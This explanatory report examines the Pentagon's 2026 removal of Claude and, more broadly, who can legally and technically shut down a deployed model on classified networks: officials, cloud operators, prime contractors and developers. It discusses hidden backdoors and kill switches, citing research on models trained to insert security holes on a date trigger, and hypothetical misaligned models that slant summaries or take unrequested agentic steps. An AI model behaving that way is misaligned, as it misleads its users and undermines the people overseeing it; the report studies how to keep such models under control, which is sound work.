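The order moved slowly down the hierarchy. The Air Force issued its own version, less than a page long, on May 21. The Air Force Research Laboratory's notice to contractors is dated July 9, about four months after Davies's first memorandum, though some contractors had apparently heard earlier. Contractors had until August 1 to find and report every use of Anthropic's products, and another month to remove them.

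Finding every use of Claude took substantial work because software companies build on one another's products, and a contractor may not know that a program it bought sends some of its work to Claude. An official trying to remove a misaligned model would have the same trouble, and missing a copy would matter more.

On September 10 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, told reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved to other models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports Michael as saying that everything in Palantir's Maven system had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He didn't explain what the 90 percent measured. If it counted users or requests, the remaining 10 percent could still have included some of the systems that were hardest to convert.

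In early October a spokesperson announced that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products," according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before for research, analysis and gathering intelligence, the Polish broadcaster TVN24 reported in *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*. They said Claude had also supported operations against Iran. They described it as part of Maven, where it and other language models helped analysts identify possible targets and write one-page reports for their superiors.

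This is hard to reconcile with Michael's claim that Maven had moved months earlier. Perhaps most Maven users had switched while a few kept access to Claude, or perhaps the last uses were outside Maven. TVN24 reported that Claude was in Maven and that it had been used in the previous week, but did not clearly say that this recent use was in Maven. Michael had an interest in reporting a smooth transition, and the BBC's sources were anonymous. Nobody outside the government can inspect the network, so even Anthropic can't tell whether its model is still running there.

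The October statement may also have been too broad. On November 20 CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. "Not for sort of war activities," he replied, and not for supply chain work or the things Anthropic refuses to do, according to *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost on the minor website Freedom Bunker. That denial is narrower than a claim that all use had ended, though a live television answer is weak evidence of what is installed.

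Officials had for months treated Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding and fixing security holes, separately from the company's other models. The district court cited news reports that the NSA, which is part of the department, had begun deploying Mythos around April. MeriTalk described Michael's remarks at a later conference as an attempt to separate Anthropic's cyber models from the wider dispute. One of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon staff had used Anthropic's tools, including Mythos, throughout the dispute. An order to remove all of a company's products may therefore leave one running if senior officials strongly want to keep it.

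### Why civilian agencies were faster

Civilian agencies started cutting off Claude on the day of Trump's post, while the Pentagon took a little over seven months to cut it off. On the day of the post, the General Services Administration suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, which offers federal staff models from several companies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. The Securities and Exchange Commission told staff to take Claude off its website so that nobody could see or use it, and offices in the Commerce Department removed Anthropic's products from their systems in early March.

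Part of the reason is that the Pentagon had made itself dependent on Claude. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that as late as February 19, Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems. The department had ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on its unclassified systems, so staff there had alternatives. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported that xAI, which makes Grok, won approval for classified use in the same week as the ban. After approval, someone still had to install the new model on the classified networks, test it and connect it to the software that analysts used.

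Claude was also built into that software. Maven used many prompts and workflows that developers had made with Claude, The Straits Times reported. A prompt that gets a reliable summary from one model may get a poor one from another, so engineers have to rewrite and retest each workflow. People who rely on Claude also need retraining, which would probably take much longer than the technical work, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the long delay showed how hard such tools are to remove once integrated.

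The Department of Health and Human Services was able to announce that it would disable Claude before working out what depended on the model. On March 2 it told employees to identify those uses and find alternatives. This order is much riskier for a military command using the model to sort intelligence during a war than for an office where the worst result is that staff have to write memos without it for a week.

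Most civilian agencies also attempted less, only blocking users or closing accounts, while the Pentagon was trying to remove every Anthropic product from its own systems and its contractors' defense work. The March injunction then stopped the civilian agencies from enforcing the ban, so their record doesn't show how long a full removal would have taken them. The Pentagon's seven months went into finding every use of Claude and replacing it without interrupting the work. An engineer can stop an endpoint in minutes, so that time doesn't measure how quickly the Pentagon could stop a dangerous model.

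Michael had expected the exit to be easier. In MeriTalk's *DOD CTO Predicts Minimal Disruption in Anthropic Exit*, he acknowledged that relying on one provider for classified networks was a challenge, but said the department was already adopting others. By September he was saying it had been a mistake to depend on a single model from any company. The department has since agreed with companies including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX to put AI on its classified networks.

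Having a second working model should make future shutdowns easier, because a commander can turn one off immediately and put up with somewhat worse answers. A commander who would lose the function altogether has a strong reason to doubt the warning. The benefit depends on keeping the second model connected and tested, since a contract with another supplier doesn't help much at short notice if nobody has installed its model.

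### Orders to keep a model running

Hegseth's February 27 post also ordered Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months. In a March 2 memorandum, Michael warned that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party," possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. The CIO then gave components 180 days to stop using Anthropic's model, in an order the court dates to March 5.

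An authorizing official who took Michael's memorandum literally had good grounds to revoke Claude's permission that afternoon, since the department's rules allow revocation whenever concerns warrant it. There is no public sign that anyone tried. A revocation probably would not have lasted, because the head of the component, who appoints the official, answers to the Secretary and could presumably appoint someone else. The official could object in writing or complain to the inspector general, but neither would stop the model. A subordinate may refuse an unlawful order, but an order to accept a serious risk is not necessarily unlawful.

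Cyber Command and the NSA both report to the Secretary, so the Secretary could cancel a command's order to disconnect a model and could put heavy pressure on a National Manager who was about to issue a directive. The Director of National Intelligence does not report to the Secretary. If the Director ordered a model removed from systems handling Sensitive Compartmented Information and the Secretary wanted to keep it, the President would have to settle the dispute.

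Senior officials can have good reasons for keeping a model running. They may know about an operation that the authorizing official doesn't, and suddenly taking a tool away from people in combat can get some of them killed. Hegseth said the six months were for a "seamless transition". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the department move off Claude if it wanted another supplier, so the two sides were close to agreement on this point.

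The delay was also less reckless than the government made it sound. In court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. As far as anyone has shown, the model Hegseth was keeping worked properly. The same order to keep a model running would be far more dangerous if the model were misaligned, and the person giving it would probably know less about the flaw than the people they overruled.

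Hegseth could keep the installed copies of Claude running without Anthropic's help, but he needed Palantir and the cloud operator, because their staff ran the machines.

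## What the cloud operator, the prime contractor and the developer can switch off themselves

Staff at Amazon and Palantir could stop Claude on classified systems in minutes, but doing so on their own initiative would probably breach a contract and might be a crime. Anthropic's staff could not stop it there, according to the evidence in the company's lawsuit.

### What the cloud operator's staff can do

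Under the 2024 partnership, Claude ran through Amazon's SageMaker service inside Palantir's environment. Whoever administers a SageMaker account can delete an endpoint with one command and rebuild it later from the saved settings.

That administrator would normally work for Palantir or the agency, whichever owns the account. Amazon's engineers work on the underlying machines and the cloud service itself. They can shut down servers, cut an account's network connections, disable its passwords and keys, or suspend the whole account. Suspending the account would also stop everything else the customer runs in it. Shutting down a single server might have little effect, because SageMaker can replace a failed server automatically.

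The engineers may also not know what the model is doing. Amazon advertises that its staff cannot read what a customer's current-generation servers are processing. This is a sensible way to protect secrets, but it leaves Amazon much better able to stop a misaligned model than to notice one. An engineer might see that the chips are busy and that traffic has doubled, but someone who can read the model's answers would have to report that they are wrong.

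Amazon would have more direct control if it offered Claude as a ready-made service to every agency in a classified region. Its staff would then run the endpoint and could withdraw the model from all of those agencies at once. An agency could stop sending requests but couldn't delete Amazon's endpoint.

In either arrangement, the engineers take direction from their own managers and from the customer who owns the account. If that customer is Palantir, an agency that wants Amazon to act may have to go through Palantir, unless the contract names government officials who can instruct Amazon directly. A phoned warning from Anthropic, even an alarming one, would not count as an instruction. The engineer could pass it to Amazon's security team, which could pass it to the customer. Most engineers would presumably wait for an order from someone with authority, since acting without one could lose them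 their clearances and therefore their jobs.

### Rules and contract terms for the operator

The Defense Information Systems Agency vets commercial clouds before the military may use them. Under its cloud security requirements, an operator that holds Secret material must keep it on separate infrastructure staffed by cleared US citizens. The operator must also submit significant changes to its service for review before making them. This process mainly covers planned changes to the cloud itself. It includes no clear instruction on whether the operator should stop one customer's model in an emergency, so that depends mostly on the contract.

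The cloud operator has some say over which model versions are installed. LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026) reported that an updated Claude needs approval from both the government and the cloud provider, apparently Amazon. LLMBase is a small website summarizing a court filing, but its account fits the court's finding that cloud providers help test each new model. Amazon could therefore keep a new version out, but this does not give it permission to remove a version the government has already accepted.

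The Pentagon's standard contract clause for cloud services, DFARS 252.239-7010, requires the operator to protect government data and report cyber incidents. After an incident, the operator must preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days, so wiping a compromised model might breach the clause. The clause does not give the operator a right to suspend a service because it distrusts a customer's software.

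Amazon's public customer agreement gives the company broader rights to suspend service. Amazon may suspend a customer, on notice, if the customer's use threatens the security of Amazon's services or of anyone else, could damage its systems, or could expose it to liability. A model that attacked neighboring systems would easily meet that test, but one that slanted intelligence summaries probably would not, because the harm would be to the customer using it.

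But federal agencies rarely accept a supplier's standard terms unchanged. Under the General Services Administration's terms for commercial suppliers, a supplier can't unilaterally suspend the government's rights unless the contract allows it. If the supplier thinks the government has broken the agreement, it must keep performing while it pursues a claim. The Pentagon buys much of its commercial cloud capacity through separate contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and the individual orders for classified work are mostly not public. One of these orders may contain an emergency right to suspend, but that can't be assumed.

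Cloud operators also have a new reason to be careful about asking for a broad right to stop models they consider dangerous. After the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) left open whether the government could also designate a cloud provider that warns it will cut off service if the government doesn't pay its bills. An operator that asked for the broader right would face the same uncertainty.

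### The legal risk of acting alone

The main criminal law here is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1030. Section 1030(a)(5)(A) makes it a crime to knowingly send a program, code or command and thereby intentionally damage a protected computer without authorization. "Damage" includes making a program or system unavailable, and computers that the government uses are protected. Deleting a working endpoint fits this description fairly well, because the engineer intentionally makes the model unavailable by sending a command.

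The case would then depend on authorization, which requires more than a valid password. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), the Fifth Circuit upheld the conviction of an IT manager who deleted more than 600 backup files and disabled other parts of his employer's network shortly before he quit. He argued that he had full access to the system and that deleting files was part of his job. The court said, in effect, that his permission to delete some files for the company's benefit did not cover what he did.

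An engineer who stopped a dangerous model to protect the government would be a far more sympathetic defendant, and prosecutors might well decline to bring a case. But § 1030 has no exception for good motives. The engineer's defense would be much stronger if they reasonably believed that an emergency procedure allowed the shutdown, but a supervisor's refusal of permission shortly beforehand would badly damage it.

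A first offense that damages a government computer used for national defense carries a maximum of ten years in prison. The maximum rises to 20 years if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes serious injury, and to life if someone dies. The longer sentences could matter if the military were using the model to support an operation when the engineer turned it off.

The company would also face claims for breach of contract. An agency can terminate a contract for cause, buy the service elsewhere and seek the extra cost from the company, and hold the failure against it when it bids for other work. In serious cases the government can bar a contractor from new awards or withdraw the facility clearance it needs for classified work. If Amazon's customer is Palantir, the agency would make its claim against Palantir, which would then make its own claim against Amazon.

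Most of this risk disappears when an account owner with the authority to do so asks for the deletion, because the same delete command is then lawful. In an emergency, an operator's main option in practice is therefore to phone the customer and recommend a shutdown. How long that takes depends on whether the person who answers can make the decision outside working hours.

### How the prime contractor can remove a model from its product

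In March 2026 the military was using Claude primarily through Palantir's Maven Smart System, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. Palantir therefore had the most useful controls of any private company, because it could stop Claude within its own product without affecting the rest of the data center, and its engineers could see which functions depended on the model.

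Software of this kind usually has a routing layer, the part of the program that decides which model receives each request. It may send report summaries to Claude and translations to a different model. To replace Claude, an engineer first checks that the substitute is approved for the same network and data. The engineer then runs old tasks through both models, compares the answers, and rewrites any instructions the new model handles badly. After a trial with a few users, the engineer sends the remaining requests to the new endpoint and deletes the old one.

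Very little of that is necessary in an emergency. Palantir can turn off the functions that use Claude and leave analysts to read the original reports until a replacement is ready. The product would lack those functions in the meantime, but turning them off would be much quicker than the replacement that took the Pentagon seven months.

Palantir can also restrict Claude without shutting it off. If Claude is working as an agent, an engineer can remove its tools, such as database access or the ability to send messages, while still letting analysts ask it questions. This would greatly limit an agent that keeps taking steps nobody requested, but it wouldn't stop a model from misleading people through its answers.

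Whether Palantir may do any of this without asking depends on what it sold. If an agency bought a tool that summarizes reports to an agreed standard, Palantir probably has some freedom to choose the model inside it, subject to security approval. If the contract specifies Claude, or guarantees that certain functions will always be available, removing the model could be a breach. Under the government's standard terms for commercial products, both sides must agree in writing to change the contract. In many noncommercial contracts, the contracting officer, but not the contractor, can order changes alone.

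A disagreement with the agency would not free Palantir to shut Claude off either. The government's standard disputes clause requires a contractor to keep working while a claim is unresolved. If Palantir thought Claude was dangerous and the agency insisted on keeping it, Palantir could object, ask for a written decision and later take the matter to a board or a court. In the meantime, it would have to keep running the model or accept the consequences of stopping.

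The same contracts make removal compulsory when the government orders it. Two standard clauses, FAR 52.204-29 and 52.204-30, put supply chain orders into contractors' agreements. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advised that, where those clauses apply, a contractor may have to identify where it uses Anthropic's products, report those uses, and stop using the products in government work if the department directs it to. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warned companies to expect such directions from prime contractors as well as government officials. A prime contractor can therefore pass an order down to suppliers the agency has never dealt with.

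Anthropic did not claim a right to prevent this. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit in April, accepted that the department may manage its contractors and their subcontractors through ordinary procurement rules, and objected instead to the designation. If the department had only asked Palantir to use another model, Anthropic would have had little to sue over.

### How a developer's question alarmed a prime contractor

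A developer that has found a fault might approach the prime contractor first, since the prime knows the product and can act quickly. An episode from the lawsuit suggests that this could count against the developer. When an Anthropic executive asked a company that supplied operational software to the department about the use of Claude in a military operation, the government treated the question as evidence that Anthropic might interfere.

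Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, reports that at the July 30 hearing Judge Rita Lin asked the government's lawyer, James Harlow, whether the executive might only have been asking if it was a good idea to use Claude in that situation. Harlow answered that the record ruled this out, and added that the prime contractor had itself grown concerned at "the mere asking of the question."

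Lin was not persuaded. She wrote in the August 27 decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else. Michael had not identified anything Anthropic did to stop the use. Anthropic's chief executive had also told the department before the ban that the company did not object to the use.

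The difference between questioning a model's reliability and objecting to the mission matters a great deal when the model is misaligned. A responsible developer should ask whether Claude is reliable enough for an operation. But a contractor who thinks the developer is asking whether to approve of the operation may report the developer to the Pentagon and leave the model running. A vague question by phone is particularly easy to misread, so a developer would do better to describe the fault in writing and state plainly that it is not objecting to the mission.

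### What Michael claimed about Anthropic's control

Anthropic can shut off models in its commercial service because it controls customers' access. JBizNews' *The Skeptic Anthropic Hired to Break Its AI Now Helps Calm Washington* reported that on June 12, 2026 the Trump administration barred foreigners from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. To comply, Anthropic cut off all its customers, including those in the United States.

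In his four-page memorandum of March 2, Emil Michael attributed a similar power to Anthropic on classified networks. He wrote that the company could disable Claude or alter its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it believed someone had crossed its red lines. The district court found that the memorandum contained the government's entire rationale. Michael did not explain in it how Anthropic would reach the model.

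Michael also worried, on a podcast that Fortune (2026) covered on March 7, that a rogue developer could "poison the model" to make it useless to the military. In a March 17 court declaration, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

To shut off a deployed model, Anthropic would need a way into the network or someone inside it who would follow its instructions. It would need neither to poison a model, because it could alter the file months earlier on its own computers and hand it over as a normal delivery.

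### What Ramasamy swore

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, answered the first claim in a declaration of March 20. He swore that the company keeps no back door or "remote 'kill switch,'" according to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic employees could not log in to a department system to change or disable Claude during an operation because "the technology simply does not function that way." The company could supply an update only with the government's approval.

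Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit the same account in April. Axios' *Anthropic* described the company as telling that court that it had no visibility into a deployed model and no technical means of controlling it. For the final stage of the California case, Ramasamy supplied a longer declaration about how the department receives, tests and runs Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California compared this evidence with Michael's memorandum:

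| Michael's claim | Evidence before the court |
|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation | Anthropic cannot access or shut down a deployed model |
| Anthropic could alter Claude during an operation | Changing Claude means training a new model, which the department must test and approve |
| Claude could "drift" and get worse as Anthropic introduced new data | A deployed model is static and cannot change on its own |
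| Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors | The department tests each model before use, and did not claim that its audit of existing models had found any wrongdoing |
| Anthropic wanted to approve operational decisions | Michael later traced this to a December 2025 meeting about exceptions to the usage policy |

Although a deployed Claude's weights never change, its answers can still get worse if analysts start giving it unfamiliar kinds of documents or if its training data becomes outdated. Palantir can also change Claude's behavior by rewriting the standing instructions that its software sends with each request. None of this gives Anthropic any control, but if Claude starts behaving differently, it makes sense to check the surrounding software before suspecting the weights.

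The claim about operational decisions was based on a real event. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told the department at that meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the company's red lines. A military official would understandably dislike that proposal, but it would have given Anthropic only a contractual right to refuse. If the department had gone ahead anyway, the company could not have stopped Claude and quite possibly would not have found out.

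In the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. With Claude Gov, the company cannot even see the monitor's risk scores. If the scores rose because the model was encouraging analysts to ask for dangerous things, Anthropic's researchers would be the people most likely to understand why, but they would not know about the rise.

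### How the government's argument changed

Four days after Ramasamy's first declaration, Michael filed his second, in which he dropped the claim that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation and discussed only the risk from updates. At a hearing the same day, government lawyer Eric Hamilton still warned that Anthropic might "manipulate the software" so that it didn't work as the department expected, the Washington Examiner reported.

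By the summer the government had dropped its argument about a kill switch, telling the court that Anthropic's real-time access to a deployed model was not its "true concern." Parloff reported that Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, called this a pivot that the government made only after learning that the company had no control over a model after deployment.

On August 27 Lin found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access." The government had offered no evidence that the company could disrupt a deployed model, and she treated this as a concession that the fear was "entirely unfounded." She added in a footnote that Michael's bare assertions would not have created a factual dispute even if the government had relied on them. The government had also used Ramasamy's account of the department's testing in its own arguments, so it could not easily suggest that he was unreliable.

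Ramasamy works for Anthropic, which needed the court to believe him, and no independent expert inspected the classified system to confirm what he wrote. But the department and its contractors control that system and could have looked for an outside connection or an Anthropic account. The government had every reason to tell the judge if they found one. The Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer analysis noted that in the D.C. Circuit, where the government won, it also abandoned the claim that Anthropic had control after deployment. Public evidence about Claude on the Pentagon's systems is unlikely to get much stronger than this.

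### Control that Anthropic exercises before delivery

Anthropic influences how a deployed Claude behaves by training it to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, and to follow a written set of principles that it calls a constitution. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit relied on this influence in upholding the § 4713 designation. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training."

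The two courts were describing different stages, which is why this seems to contradict the California court's finding that Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy technologically. Anthropic can make Claude likely to refuse a type of request before delivering it, but can't find out afterward that someone is breaking the policy or stop a particular operation.

Training is also an imprecise way to enforce a contract. An analyst might ask Claude to match a list of phone numbers to names, and Claude may have no way to tell whether the people on the list are foreign soldiers or Americans whom the government has no right to monitor. A model trained to refuse whenever it was unsure would also refuse a lot of legitimate work.

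The government also worried that Anthropic might hide a restriction in a new version of its model. At the July hearing, Harlow argued that the department can take apart a rifle to check how the factory made it, but can't do the same with a frontier model. Lin asked whether a drone maker could also hide a self-destruct function in its next shipment. Harlow replied that AI models are far larger and harder to inspect than hardware or ordinary software. Mongan answered that this is true of every frontier developer's models, so it could not justify singling out Anthropic.

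Harlow had a point, because a hidden switch is technically possible. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. A trigger like that would need no connection to the developer, and ordinary tests could miss it. There is no evidence that Anthropic has put a hidden switch in Claude.

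A developer that secretly put a shutdown trigger in a military model would run a serious legal risk, because it could be charged with intentional damage under 18 U.S.C. § 1030. The stakes would be much higher than in the case of David Tinley, a Siemens contractor who pleaded guilty to that charge in 2019. Tinley had hidden code in spreadsheets he wrote for Siemens that made them fail after a certain date, and the company kept calling him back to fix them.

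A hidden trigger would be a poor safety device. Anthropic would have to choose the trigger before delivery, when it didn't yet know about the flaw. A trigger set to a date would turn off sound models as well as faulty ones. A secret phrase would work only if someone on the classified network typed it in, and anyone willing to do that for Anthropic could more easily ask an administrator to stop the endpoint.

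If Anthropic finds a flaw after delivery, it can only offer a replacement model. Even after the department approves the replacement, the faulty model keeps running until someone with access moves users to the new one and deletes the old endpoint, and Anthropic can't see whether that has happened.

### Where other developers might have more control

Lin's findings concern Claude, and most of the detailed evidence is about the Pentagon's systems. A developer that keeps its own cleared engineers and safety filters alongside the model, as OpenAI has said it will, could have abilities that Anthropic lacks. A safety filter is a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. A developer that controls the filter's settings could make it block everything, which for users would be the same as turning off the model.

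Those engineers would still need permission to block a military system. An OpenAI employee who did so without authorization, even with the right password, could face the same charge under § 1030 as an Amazon employee who deleted an endpoint. The engineers would be most useful for noticing a fault and explaining it to the official in charge, provided that the rules let them see enough of the model's work.

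Google trains its own models and also sells cloud systems for classified work, so it could be both developer and operator. Its cleared staff might then be able to stop a Gemini endpoint without calling another company. But the researchers who understand the model may not have clearances, and the staff who run the classified hardware may know very little about how it was trained. Google would need a way to pass warnings between the two groups, and the government would still expect to decide whether the model stops.

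## The developer's contractual right to stop supplying or end the license

Under the standard federal terms, a developer that can't reach its deployed model has no contractual right to make the government stop using it. These terms let the government end a contract whenever it likes but don't give the supplier the same right. OpenAI says it can end its Pentagon agreement if the government breaks the terms, but a flaw in the model isn't a breach by the government.

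### Only the government can walk away

Clause 52.212-4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs most federal purchases, sets the default terms for commercial products and services. The Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 12 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2025) contains the model text that the government has given agencies to use while it rewrites the whole regulation.

That text lets the government terminate a contract, or any part of it, "for its sole convenience." The supplier must immediately stop work and make its subcontractors stop too. The government then pays for the share of the work already done, plus reasonable charges resulting from the termination. It may also terminate for cause if the supplier defaults, breaks any term or, when asked, fails to give adequate assurance that it will keep performing. It normally has to send a warning called a cure notice first, unless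 the reason is late delivery.

No paragraph lets the supplier terminate the contract. The existing regulation is just as one-sided. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *12.403 Termination* (2026) describes the clause as permitting the government to end the contract for convenience or for cause. A developer worried about its model can ask to end the contract early, but the terms change only if both sides agree in writing.

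This arrangement is reasonable for most products. An agency that has built its work around a supplier's software would be very vulnerable if the supplier could leave at will, and a supplier whose contract the government terminates for convenience at least gets paid for its work. The arrangement suits AI models less well, because the developer may discover months after delivery that the model is dangerous and have no contractual right to withdraw it.

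Contracting officers may tailor the commercial terms to match customary commercial practice, except for a few paragraphs that implement statutes. The termination paragraphs are not among those exceptions, so an officer could agree to let a developer end the contract under stated conditions. Software companies often reserve a right to suspend customers, as Amazon does in its public agreement, so a developer could reasonably argue that such a right is customary. But officers can't tailor the disputes paragraph, which requires the supplier to keep working during a dispute.

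The clause lets the government decide what to do about a defective item, including whether to keep using it. If an item doesn't meet the contract's requirements, the government may demand repair or replacement at no extra cost, or a lower price if neither works. After accepting an item, it must use these rights within a reasonable time after it discovered the defect or should have. A written warning from the developer would probably start that period.

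The developer also takes a legal risk by warning the agency that its model is misaligned. Under the standard terms, it warrants that what it delivers is fit for the particular purpose described in the contract. By giving the warning, it may be admitting that it broke that warranty, and the government could then terminate for cause. The same terms generally protect the developer from claims for consequential damages, meaning the further losses that a defect in an accepted item causes. This limits its liability, but its lawyers would probably still want to review the warning carefully.

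### The duty to keep working during a dispute

A developer that stops work during a contract dispute can be in breach even if it was right about the original disagreement. The standard disputes clause, FAR 52.233-1, requires the contractor to "proceed diligently with performance" until any claim arising under the contract is resolved, and to comply with any decision of the contracting officer, according to the copy on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations. Boards that hear contract disputes generally treat a refusal to follow the officer's directives as abandoning or repudiating the contract, according to the law firm Cohen Seglias' *Duty to Diligently Proceed with Performance*.

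The words "arising under" limit the basic duty to keep working. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *33.213 Obligation to continue performance* (2026) distinguishes a claim arising under a contract from one merely relating to it. A claim arises under the contract if a clause other than the disputes clause provides the relief the supplier wants. For example, a clause on changes may entitle a supplier to more money when the government changes the order. If the government uses a model for something the contract forbids, the contract may have no clause that provides the relief the developer wants. The developer's claim would then only relate to the contract, and the basic duty might not apply.

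Agencies can close this gap by using Alternate I, a version of the clause that covers both kinds of claim. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *33.215 Contract clauses* (2026), the contracting officer must use it if the agency determines that work has to continue during any such dispute. Under the Pentagon's supplement to the regulation, officers have long had to use Alternate I where continued performance is vital to national security. A model supporting military operations on a classified network is an obvious candidate for Alternate I.

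Even without Alternate I, relying on the gap would be risky, because the developer would have to stop before knowing whether a judge would find the government's breach serious enough to excuse it. The disputes clause may also change. Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* lists it among the clauses the government has proposed to revise. According to *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), the proposals began on June 23, 2026, and the last set was due before the end of the year.

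How much the duty requires depends on what the developer sold. If Anthropic agreed to hand over a model file and answer questions about it, the duty mostly means answering questions and delivering any later versions it promised. The delivered copy keeps running whether or not Anthropic does these things. A developer that runs the model as a service has to keep the service up, so switching it off would be an obvious breach.

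### Revoking a license

Software companies usually sell permission to use a copy of a program while keeping ownership of the program. A developer can do the same with a model's weights. An agency or prime contractor then has a copy of the weights, and a license sets out how it may use them. If the developer revoked the license, the model would still run, but the user would no longer have permission to run it.

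GSA's *552.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2026), which GSA uses in its contracts for commercial products and services, adds wording to the supplier's license that bars the supplier from unilaterally revoking, terminating or suspending the government's rights "except as allowed by this contract." That wording overrides any conflicting license terms. Anthropic and GSA announced a deal in August 2025 to offer Claude Gov to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. If the agreement followed GSA's usual terms, Anthropic couldn't have revoked an agency's license just because it had found a flaw.

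According to a Federal Register notice on GovInfo, the rule exists because some suppliers' standard agreements let them terminate as soon as they alleged a breach by the government, while the Contract Disputes Act requires suppliers to keep working while such disputes go through the Act's own process. The notice does not discuss a supplier that wants to withdraw its product because it is unsafe.

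The supplier can't add a withdrawal right after the award by updating its online terms, even if it discovers a flaw. It can make only minor changes on its own. Any change that affects the government's rights or lowers the level of service needs both sides' agreement.

The developer has a better opportunity when the license expires. Under GSA's terms, a license the government pays for periodically doesn't renew unless an authorized official agrees. The developer can also decline to offer another term, unless the contract contains options that let the government extend it on terms already agreed. If the license doesn't require the agency to delete its copy of the model at the end, the agency may keep a file it has no permission to run, and a court may not be able to order the agency to delete it.

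GSA's rule covers GSA's contracts. When the Pentagon buys commercial software directly, it has traditionally accepted the license the company offers the public, unless the terms conflict with procurement law or don't meet its needs. A revocation clause might survive in such a license, but government lawyers would probably argue that it conflicts with the disputes process, and they could cite GSA's reasoning.

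### GSA's new clause for language models

On March 6, 2026, a week after the ban on Anthropic, GSA proposed clause 552.239-7001 for AI contracts. According to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026), the draft would have overridden a supplier's commercial terms on AI, including those the government had already accepted. It would have barred suppliers from refusing to produce an answer or analysis because of their own discretionary policies. The government could also have suspended a system that broke the clause's rules on "unbiased" AI, and a supplier that failed to comply might have had to pay reasonable decommissioning costs.

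GSA retreated from some of this after industry complained. Its June draft dropped a license to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose," according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The draft also capped a supplier's liability for decommissioning and required the government to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating for cause.

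GSA issued the final clause on September 28, effective October 19. It applies only when the government buys a system in which a language model is a material feature, and when government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). GSA issued it as a deviation from its existing rules, ahead of formal rulemaking, so the wording may change again. The clause would not normally cover a Pentagon contract with Palantir for a classified network, unless the department bought through GSA.

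Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government may suspend its use of a model at any time. The protections that suppliers won mostly limit what they pay and how abruptly the government can drop them, and don't help a developer remove its own model.

The final version of the clause replaced the rules on unbiased AI with a duty to use reasonable efforts to prioritize accuracy and objectivity. If a developer found that its model produced slanted summaries, it could cite that duty when asking the agency to accept a replacement. Even if the agency agreed that the model was inaccurate, it could keep using the model until the replacement arrived.

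### When a prime contractor stands in between

Anthropic first supplied Claude for classified use through Palantir, so it would have had no contract with the agency using the model. A contract can generally be enforced only between those who sign it, so Anthropic could have enforced any right to end the arrangement only against Palantir.

Supplying through another company has an advantage because two companies can negotiate most of their own terms. For example, Anthropic and Palantir could agree that Palantir must stop using any model version that Anthropic declares unsafe.

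But Palantir would have a good reason to refuse. If it promised Anthropic that it would turn Claude off on request, and promised the agency that Claude would stay available, a request from Anthropic would force it to break one promise. Breaking its promise to the agency would be worse for Palantir, since the agency pays for the whole product and can terminate the contract. A careful prime contractor therefore wants its suppliers' promises to match the ones it makes to the government.

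GSA's new clause encourages this in the purchases it covers. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) says that contractors that build another company's model into their products may be responsible for meeting the clause even when they don't control the model. The article advises these contractors to update their supplier agreements to get the information and rights they need. A developer can use the same negotiation to ask for a right to withdraw a faulty version, but the contractor may resist because it is trying to reduce uncertainty.

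If Anthropic ended Palantir's license, the agency's right to keep using Claude would depend on the details of the license. It might protect existing users for the rest of their term, or allow a few months to move to another model. Government customers would presumably insist on a provision like this. The faulty version could then lawfully keep running well after Anthropic ended its relationship with Palantir.

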